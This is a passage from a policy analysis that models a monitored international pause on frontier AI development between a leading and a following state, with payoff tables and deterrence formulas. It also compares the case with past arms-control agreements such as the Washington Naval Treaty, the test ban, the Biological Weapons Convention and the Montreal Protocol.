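A race is harder to stop when the rivals are unequal, because the state behind has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will stop. Under the same formulas, a leader with an 88% chance of winning pauses unconditionally once the cost of catastrophe reaches about 1.4, while the state behind keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range in between "Subversion", because the state behind uses the leader's caution to overtake it.

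The forum post and the paper also model a pause differently. In the forum post, nobody wins if nobody builds, and how bad it is to lose does not affect the threshold. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the contest continues safely during a pause, and the stronger side probably wins it. Lao Mein's objection to a freeze fits the second version, in which a pause confirms China's second place.

Accumulated risk can also turn a deadlock into a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round on its own is a deadlock, because unsafe development earns more points and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players 68 each before counting the risk of losing everything. If the maximum accumulated risk exceeds about 13%, the safe pair does better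 and the race becomes a dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game partly because it could start a war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected the United States to gain permanent military superiority might attack American data centers and chip factories to prevent it. Fear of such a war is a non-safety motive in the sense used here, and even a government that dismissed the risk of losing control of AI could have it.

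Most of these models assume that both sides see the danger the same way. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. A model must give each country its own payoffs to study an agreement between a government that fears the danger and one that does not.

### A monitored pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an agreement between two rivals with different motives, a leader and a follower. Each considers pausing research on more capable AI while continuing safety research. A country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of what it would then have, minus its costs. Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control over the rival at 4, and gives each side half of that control if both pause or both race. These values are illustrative, as are the risks and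 costs in the table. Gan writes that there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control.

| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if the country survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 10% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it advances and the rival does not answer | 20% | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both advance | 40% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

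This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race (0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs), but it would gain another 0.7 from a successful breakout.

The two countries can pay for monitoring to deter a breakout. If monitoring catches the cheat in time, the other country restarts its program and both end up in the race. The time available for this is the response window, in which a state must discover a breakout and answer it before the breakout becomes decisive. With a window of w months and monitoring that produces m findings a month on average, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

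m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

The quantity ξ measures the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the countries need about 0.032 findings a month, which gives them a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. This is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a cheating country's payoff would fall from 3.2 to 1.0 if it were caught, making its expected payoff 2.5, the same as for complying. A country determined to cheat anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, so a government that wants to lower that chance must pay for more monitoring.

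Monitoring also has a maximum that each country will pay for. Gan sets its price at 27 for each unit of m, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause:

m ≤ (C − R) / 27 = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056

An agreement is possible only if both countries will pay for the monitoring needed for deterrence. The amount needed equals the most they will pay for at a critical response window of 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, they would have to spend more on monitoring than the pause is worth to them. With a longer one, they can agree, although Gan notes that racing also remains a stable outcome if each expects the other to race.

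### Why the agreement runs out

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. At first it gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, and the rest from its own research. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so diffusion slows as the follower approaches a leader that has paused. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause therefore needs 12 months to catch up.

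While both sides comply, the gap in capability stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A breakout that begins later in the pause can use more computing power and takes less time.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Gain from the pause |
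|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring, even though nobody has cheated and the leader is no further ahead or behind than when both sides signed. By comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, has a five-year pause. Growth in computing power shortens the catch-up time, so limiting new chips as well as training would slow or stop the decline.

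The date depends heavily on the inputs, as Gan's variations show.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
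| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower gets only 41% of its progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, though an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive.

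Gan models a generic leader and follower, and China is probably stronger than the follower in his main example, whose own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. China has 11% of the world's AI computing power, which is at least 12% of the American amount. If China used its chips as productively as American companies use theirs, its research capacity would be at least 35% of the American level under Gan's assumptions. He finds that a follower with 27% of the leader's research capacity could sustain an agreement until month 8.0, and one with 42% until month 2.5. Controls on chip exports would therefore make a pause easier to sustain, although Beijing regards them as hostile.

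Gan also treats the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, at month 39.6. If reaching that stage first were all that mattered, overtaking the paused leader would not be decisive.

### When the leader is too frightened to restart

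A threat to restart development deters cheating only if the cheated country would rather race than wait. In Gan's example, its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so the threat is credible. With his other inputs unchanged, the threat stops being credible once the leader puts the risk of catastrophe in a race above about 53%. The leader is then in a game of chicken, and a follower who knows this can cheat without expecting the leader to restart.

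Lao Mein warned of this danger in 2023. Gan finds the same problem when he replaces the mild risks in his example with those of the scenario behind his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At the start of the pause, the threat to restart the race is not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. An agreement is possible only between then and month 10.4.

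Less fear of catastrophe does not necessarily make an agreement last longer. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28%, the leader would restart at once, but both countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Fear therefore has to be strong enough to make a pause worthwhile, but weak enough to keep the threat of a race believable. A follower with other motives might avoid this problem on its own side, since a fear of losing power need not grow with the danger of AI.

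### Replacing the follower's motive

Gan assumes that both countries have the same fear of catastrophe. The following calculation, which is original to this report, changes only what the follower fears. It keeps Gan's values for the leader's payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the follower's 12-month catch-up time.

| What the follower fears | C, T, R, S | Gain from a joint pause | Critical window |
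|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, as in Gan's example | 2.5, 3.2, 1.0, 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 months |
| Nothing | 2.8, 4.2, 2.2, 0.8 | 0.6 | About 54 months |
| A political loss of 0.9 if either side advances | 2.8, 3.3, 1.3, −0.1 | 1.5 | About 5.2 months |
| A political loss of 0.9 only if its rival advances | 2.8, 4.2, 1.3, −0.1 | 1.5 | About 11.9 months |
| A political loss of 1.5 only if it advances itself | 2.8, 2.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.1 | None; it pauses anyway |

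**A follower that sees no danger in AI** still prefers a joint pause to a race, because the pause saves it 0.6 in development costs. It is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a deadlock, and would be willing to sign. But it would gain 1.4 more from a breakout than from compliance, and it would spend little on monitoring. It would need a response window of about 54 months and has at most 12, so no agreement holds. Even a brief pause would be possible only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of Gan's figure. Matched safety research extends Gan's agreement by more than six months, but it would not make the pause more valuable to a government that sees no danger to reduce.

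Washington, the leader, would also need about 54 months if it had no fear of catastrophe and no other reason to stop, but Gan assumes that its window is 12 months. The prospect of saving money could lead either government to negotiate but would not keep it from cheating.

**A political loss whenever either side advances** is closest to Wentworth's argument, in which American AI threatens the Party as much as Chinese AI does. A loss of 0.9 exactly replaces what the follower gained from lower catastrophe risk in Gan's example. The critical window is slightly shorter than with fear of catastrophe, because a breakout now brings only 0.5 more than compliance. If the other inputs stay the same, the agreement could last until about month 27. In this model, a ruler who fears only for his power can be a slightly more reliable partner than one who fears catastrophe. If the loss were above 1.4, he would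 be in an assurance game and would have no wish to cheat.

The likelihood of such a loss depends on what a secret program could do to the ruler who runs it. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence in the United States would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. They are concerned about American democracy, but a one-party ruler has as much reason to worry about the officials and engineers in charge of his most powerful system. A ruler who trusted them, or expected the system to be loyal, would not factor this loss into his decision.

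In the case of **a political loss only when the rival advances**, the ruler can hide his own program from his public. He wants American models stopped but would continue his own work in secret. He still gains 1.5 from a joint pause, but a breakout brings him 1.4 more than compliance, as it does for a follower without fear. The critical window is 11.9 months and only 12 are available at the start, so the agreement would fail within weeks. China's rules for chatbots leave in-house research and most state use alone, which suggests that Beijing can separate what its public sees from what its laboratories do. This case may therefore describe China better than the one in which any advance hurts the ruler.

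**If the ruler suffers a political loss only from his own program**, and that loss exceeds 1.4, he does better by pausing whatever the leader does, so he needs no agreement. But he would also refuse to restart if the leader cheated, so he could not deter a leader who still gains from a breakout, and the pause would be one-sided. Beijing has not slowed training on its own and has twice softened rules that would have taken data from its developers, which is some evidence that it does not expect a loss this large.

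For political motives to sustain an agreement, the loss must be at least about 0.6 if any advance causes it, and at least about 0.9 if only the rival's advance does. For comparison, Gan values national survival, apart from strategic control, at 1. A foreign chatbot that Beijing can block at the border would hardly do the Party that much damage. A model that could organize opposition inside China, or that strengthened American intelligence services enough to endanger the leadership, might. Wentworth's argument therefore depends on a stronger fear than the one revealed in the 2023 draft rules.

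### Deadlock, war and concessions in the same model

Gan assumes that each country gets half of the strategic control whether both pause or both race. A pause therefore never leaves the follower with a smaller share than a race would, which rules out the deadlock that Lao Mein described. Deadlock becomes possible if the follower expects half of the control from a race but less from a freeze that keeps it in second place. A follower that sees no danger would then prefer the race if the freeze left it with under 35%. With Gan's level of fear, it would prefer the race only if its share fell below about 8%. A government that fears AI would thus accept a much less favorable freeze than one that does not.

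Fear of war can replace fear of AI as a reason to pause. If the follower has no fear of losing control but faces a 30% chance of a ruinous war whenever either country advances, its payoffs become 2.8 for a joint pause, 2.7 for a breakout, 1.3 for a race and 0.5 for waiting. This is an assurance game, as Katzke and Futerman claim. If the chance of war is below 28%, however, the follower again prefers to break out. The result also requires a country advancing in secret to expect the same risk of war, and a government confident in its secrecy might not.

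Concessions, which Lao Mein expected Beijing to demand, can also substitute for fear. If a follower without fear received a concession worth 0.9 and kept it until the leader caught it cheating, its critical window would again be about 11.9 months. But a concession that lowered the leader's payoff by even 0.05 would reduce what the leader was willing to spend on monitoring and end the agreement. To secure restraint this way, Washington would have to find something that Beijing values highly and that the United States could give up with almost no loss.

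A treaty can also reduce the reward for cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much cheating first would raise a state's chance of winning the race. Limiting that gain matters most when a partner does not fear catastrophe, because the paper's other source of stability, a larger reduction in the risk of catastrophe, motivates only a government that believes in that risk.

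### Inspection, domestic factions and third countries

Gan counts only the resources that inspection uses. But inspectors may also learn where a country's data centers are weak or what its army uses them for, and Gan notes an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that such risks make arms control rare. A ruler who values secrecy for its own sake would mind these risks more than most. If the political loss comes only from the rival's advance, a rise of about 2% in the follower's monitoring cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If any advance causes the loss, both sides' monitoring costs could rise by about 70% before a pause became impossible.

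Gan also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Oye points out that answering a rival move for move requires control at home, and that arms suppliers and military planners resist canceling a weapon even when the rival has canceled its own. An American president who wanted to restart training after a Chinese breakout might face public opposition, while one who wanted to keep the pause might face companies demanding its end. Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election every four years may prefer policies that do not serve the country in the long run. China has divisions too. Its planning commission, for example, gained influence over AI rules that the internet regulator had drafted. Later leaders may also have to keep a treaty that their predecessors signed for political reasons.

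Finally, the model contains only two countries. Oye writes that cooperation generally becomes harder as the number of participants grows, and Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to leave less room for a moratorium. A third country that kept advancing would reduce the safety that both parties gained from their pause. It would also weaken the political motive, because a ruler who fears powerful models would still face those built outside the agreement. If the pause prevented less than about 60% of his political loss, he would not have enough reason to comply.

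## Past agreements between rivals who had different reasons

In Gan's model, a ruler who fears only for his power can be a reliable partner if he expects to lose enough from a race. Past agreements are a rougher test, because rivals have often signed limits for different reasons. Some of those limits lasted for decades, but in one case a party secretly broke the limit from the start. Comparing these cases helps show when Wentworth is right that the parties' reasons do not matter as long as they keep the limits.

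### Why arms control is rare

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition of arms control in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. It covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence, or reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Two enemies can have different aims from this list, but Schelling and Halperin assumed that they share an interest in avoiding "a war that neither side wants" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009).

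A single government may also have several aims at once. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses.

Arms control agreements between rivals are uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Yet the world spent about 2.2% of its output on arms in 2016, and two rivals who both armed less could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why so few agree to do so is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse because inspectors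 looking for banned weapons also learn where a base is weak or what else a factory makes, and a rival could use that knowledge in an attack.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while the other watches. Let λ be the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Success brings a gain of G, trying costs k, and S is the largest reward for compliance that the other state can offer and later withdraw. If one leaves out the discounting of future payoffs, compliance is the better choice when

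[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 39% of attempts. If the chance is 20%, monitoring must catch at least 94%. These values are illustrative, but they show why a weapon that a state can build quickly needs much closer monitoring.

Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough information about compliance that the parties can do without inspectors. Otherwise, the state that might cheat has to open its territory. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. But Coe and Vaynman,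 unlike Gan, treat the cost of monitoring as negligible.

Iraq shows the risk in any bargain with a ruler who fears for his own survival. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam resisted inspections to protect himself, while senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The fear of instability that Wentworth relied on could make inspectors unwelcome in Beijing too.

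### Bargaining with the rival and at home

Rivals who could enforce an agreement still have to settle on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that prefer either of two deals to none but disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If neither gives in at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

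Here x and y are what the better and the worse deal are worth per year to one of the states, r is the rate at which both discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without an agreement. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year. With a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year. It rises to two years at 5% and five years at 2%, because states that care more about the future have more to gain from holding out. A short, renewable pause in AI training might therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent cap. But the model allows only two deals, and Fearon acknowledges that a wider choice of compromises could bring quicker agreement.

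A lopsided deal is also harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. Suppose a deal's benefits total 1 a year, a state that cheats successfully gets 2 a year, and each state loses 1 a year without an agreement. By Fearon's formula, a state that receives 20% of the benefits will comply only if its rival can detect and answer cheating in about a quarter less time than if the state received half.

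Hard bargaining can look like a deadlock. One historian of the early Cold War concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could get from Moscow. Fearon instead points to a 1955 memo in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up forever and that America should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the race was costly but expected the Soviets to give in first. Washington could refuse a freeze on AI development today for the same reason. Lao Mein's "to tie is to lose" may describe a similar attitude in Beijing, which could refuse a freeze because it expects better terms after catching up.

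Leaders must also win domestic approval for an agreement. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation as a game at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support a leader needs. He calls the set of agreements these groups would accept a "win-set", and a deal must fall within both countries' win-sets. If a leader signs in good faith but cannot get the deal approved, Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to deliberate cheating.

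His main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised more public spending, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices, which would reduce imports. A minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and foreign pressure helped that minority win. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favored. Divisions within a country can therefore make agreement easier. The Chinese scientists who fear loss of control and the American voters who want slower development might use a foreign offer in the same way, although neither group has yet shown that it can decide policy.

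In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, which lets American negotiators demand more but makes their promises less certain. An entrenched dictatorship can keep its promises more easily, but it cannot credibly cite public opposition as a reason to refuse a concession. Putnam adds that approval need not be democratic. In China, it could depend on the army or a ministry.

### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on reasons

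In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1995) explains that judges who disagree about moral philosophy can still decide a case together by agreeing on a result and a narrow justification for it, without settling the deeper principle. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies this idea to AI, as a way for people worried about present harms and people worried about more distant ones to support the same policies.

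A later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein 2007), distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", that people can accept while disagreeing about what they require. The difference matters more between states than in a courtroom, because judges can rule on what a phrase means, while rival governments usually have nobody above them to do so. If the governments have different reasons for agreeing, each is likely to read a vague phrase in the way that suits its own reasons.

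### Five agreements

| Agreement | Main reasons | What it limited | Checks | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | All sides: budgets. Japan also wanted to keep American bases at a distance | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies and the press | Until the end of 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Both sides: fallout and fear after the Cuban crisis. Washington also hoped to hinder China's bomb | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own detectors | Still in force |
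| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | United States: low military value. Soviet Union: probably prestige and a chance to get ahead | Development, production and stockpiling | Almost none | Still in force, but Moscow broke it from the start |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Governments: health. Producers: equal rules and a market for substitutes. Poorer countries: aid and trade | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Reported data and air samples | Still in force, and now stricter |
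| US-China understanding on hacking, 2015 | United States: stolen trade secrets. China: threat of sanctions | Hacking to help companies compete | Intelligence agencies and security firms | One to three years |

After the First World War, Congress did not want to pay for the American battleship program, Britain was deep in debt, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. The Washington treaty stopped most battleship construction for ten years and set the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan had asked for 10:10:7, but American codebreakers read its telegrams and learned that it would accept less.

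The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one soon enough "from one source or another". The same powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman explain that reservists and civilian aircraft could quickly join a war, so outsiders could not tell how strong a country was, and that Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen. The comparison is unusually informative because the governments and the period were the same while the weapons differed. Spies were less reliable at judging the size of ships than at counting them. After the treaty expired, Japan built the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated its size.

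**Nuclear tests.** The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shook the leaders of both superpowers and gave them their first real push toward nuclear arms control, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Parents were also angry about radioactive fallout in milk. President Kennedy was also concerned about China's nuclear program, and his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on joint action against it, but Khrushchev would not discuss it. Still, Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers often used arms control to protect their joint dominance, and a test ban suited states that already had tested weapons.

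Washington and Moscow had negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, but the talks stalled on the number and conduct of inspections, which Khrushchev believed the Americans would use for spying. The partial ban permitted underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors. Fearon points out that each side could detect any other kind of test and respond with tests of its own. The treaty removed most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States conducted most of its more than 1,000 tests after signing, almost all of them underground.

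President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and worried that, because they were cheap, they would help poorer states more than the United States. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then greatly expanded its own program under a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat until President Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

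This is close to what Lao Mein predicted for an AI treaty. One side restrained itself because it saw little value in the weapon, while the other thought it useful, and nobody could check compliance. Mistrust contributed too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans were also cheating until he visited former American sites in 1991.

**Ozone.** In the 1980s scientists linked CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, to the loss of the ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The danger was real and widely shared, so this case is weaker evidence than the others about partners without a safety motive. But producers also had commercial reasons to support an international limit. American companies already faced domestic limits and did not want European competitors to escape them. DuPont, which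 made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed an international limit in 1986. It was working on substitutes that cost more and would sell poorly as long as CFCs remained cheap.

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking to steal trade secrets. By August 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. When Xi Jinping visited Washington the next month, the two governments promised not to steal business secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They did not rule out ordinary spying. The security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Xi was tightening control over the army's hackers at the time, which may explain much of the decline. By late 2018 American officials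 were publicly accusing China of breaking the promise.

### Side payments and issue linkage

A side payment is a benefit that one party gives another for accepting a limit. Issue linkage joins two disputes, so that a party can concede in one in exchange for a concession in the other. Either method can lead a party to accept a limit that it has no interest in for its own sake.

Japan accepted its smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Congress was unwilling to pay for strong bases on Guam and in the Philippines anyway, so the United States seemed to give up little by making a promise that Japan valued highly. In Gan's model, a follower without fear would need this kind of concession. The promise looked like a larger sacrifice in December 1941, when Japan attacked Guam and the Philippines.

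Money also helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Both initially stayed out because cheap refrigerators mattered more to them than a danger that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund of $160 million over three years to help poorer countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile to take part and comply.

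To reach the hacking understanding, Washington threatened sanctions over stolen trade secrets rather than offering payment, and Beijing avoided the sanctions by agreeing. A threat costs less than a fund, but it works only while the target expects to escape punishment by complying. After the United States imposed broad tariffs on China in 2018, partly over the theft of technology, Beijing had little left to gain by keeping its promise.

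Leaders sometimes have to make concessions at home to get an agreement approved. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising a large program of underground tests, and the Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19. President Carter offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty ratified. Putnam concludes that a concession's value depends on how much it raises the chance of approval, so a small benefit for an undecided group can help more than a large one for the whole country.

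The most obvious offer to Beijing in exchange for an AI agreement would be access to advanced American chips. It would also be one of the worst, because in Gan's model a follower with more computing power catches up sooner. Lower tariffs would not have that effect, though Beijing might not value them enough to agree.

### Whether agreements outlast the original motives

The naval treaty collapsed after the Japanese government's priorities changed. In the 1930s military officers gained power over Japan's civilian politicians, and they cared more about expansion in Asia than about the budget. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits two years later. The ratio had also given Japan the most reason to leave, as Fearon's point about lopsided deals would suggest.

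The test ban lost one of its purposes within 15 months, when China, which had refused to sign, exploded its first bomb. Fallout also faded as a political issue, largely because the treaty had worked. Washington and Moscow kept to the ban anyway. They could learn what they needed from underground tests, and whichever resumed testing in the air first would have faced protests and immediate tests by the other. Wentworth's claim holds up well here, although by then both countries gave up little by keeping to the limit.

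Ozone protection lasted for a different reason: companies that had invested in substitutes and officials who ran the fund gained an interest in keeping the rules. In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to a family of substitutes that warm the climate. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical had risen again, and air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as the source. Beijing acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

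A cap on AI training would probably be harder to keep than the test ban, because states would give up more by keeping it as chips improved. To last, it would need groups with a stake in preserving it, like those that formed around the ozone rules. Safety laboratories or makers of monitoring equipment might become such groups, but they would need more influence than developers who wanted to train larger models.

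Changes in motive can also make agreements possible. Vaynman argues that a government will not sign an agreement if it is sure its rival would cheat, but that upheaval in the rival's politics can make it unsure enough to take a chance, provided that monitoring is strict. She gives the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as an example. Washington could not tell whether Mikhail Gorbachev's government was serious, and Moscow noticed President Reagan's political troubles. The two sides failed to agree on inspections "anytime, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman describe how the two governments settled instead on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

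How a state responds to a violation also depends on its motives. In an August paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The germ weapons case fits the claim about reluctance, since the United States stayed in the convention despite its suspicions about Sverdlovsk. But it had given up those weapons because it did not want them, so it lost little by staying. In the missile case, Washington publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. A five-year delay would be far too long for any response window in Gan's examples.

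### Different motives and different readings

Americans and Soviets often disagreed about what they were negotiating. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, Washington usually wanted inspection first and disarmament later, while Moscow wanted the reverse. The entry adds that Russian distinguishes between disarming voluntarily and disarming someone by force, but English uses one word for both.

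Wording caused trouble even in the test ban. The English text forbids underground tests that spread radioactive "debris" across a border, while the Russian text refers to radioactive fallout, which suggests a larger amount. Both countries carried out tests that leaked, and each complained about the other. The dispute never threatened the treaty because the leaks were accidental and the rule was otherwise clear.

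The Biological Weapons Convention and the hacking understanding were easier to abuse, because their limits depended on a party's purpose. The convention allows dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful uses, and a laboratory developing a vaccine may need the same germs as one developing a weapon. A hacker who copies the plans of an aircraft engine could likewise be working for an air force or for a company that makes airliners. Chinese officials, who regard economic strength as part of national security, had little reason to draw the line between the two where Washington did. In both agreements, the country with the different motive had the most room to interpret the rule in its own favor.

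The other three agreements limited things that outsiders could count or detect, such as ships, explosions and gases in the air, and they held much longer. Five cases cannot prove that this is why they held longer, but they suggest that two governments with different reasons should limit something measurable, such as the amount of computing power in a training run, instead of banning AI that is "destabilizing" or "unsafe". Beijing could read "destabilizing" as covering political speech, and Washington could read it as covering Chinese weapons.

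### What a list of treaties leaves out

Studies of signed agreements mostly leave out the cases in which no agreement was possible. Fearon warns that states rarely negotiate seriously when they expect the result to be unenforceable. Fear of cheating then seems unimportant in the talks that do take place, because it has already prevented the others. He also relays an argument by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states promise only what they expect to be able to enforce. A good record of compliance may therefore mean that treaties require little. Kennedy and Khrushchev kept the ban they could verify and gave up the one that would have required a greater sacrifice.

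The five cases above are a biased sample because all of them produced an agreement, including the two that went badly. A fairer sample would include every weapon that rivals might have limited, such as interwar bombers and most of the nuclear arsenals of the 1950s. Coe and Vaynman include failures in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, and attribute them to the dangers of inspection. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a better form of inspection would have prevented.

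### Where AI differs

**Dual use.** AI resembles interwar aviation more than battleships because the same chips can train a medical model or a military one, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. In the 1920s the powers could in theory have solved their problem by banning all motor vehicles and aircraft, including civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that such a ban would have been easier to check but would have sacrificed the economic value of those machines. Similarly, a cap on all large training runs would spare inspectors from judging what a model is for, but both countries would lose the commercial benefits of better models.

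A navy had years to respond to a new battleship, but in Gan's scenario a leading developer at full speed needs only 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes about three months. These figures are assumptions rather than forecasts, but if they are roughly right, parties could not rely on the slow discovery of violations that sustained the naval treaty. The test ban is no better a guide, because a single atmospheric test gave nobody a decisive advantage.

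Governments owned the battleships and bombs covered by past agreements, but companies build most frontier AI models. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, describes this as an opportunity because only about two dozen organizations in the two countries work at the frontier, compared with tens of thousands of exporters affected by the trade war. It warns that the opportunity is shrinking as companies publish powerful models that anyone can run.

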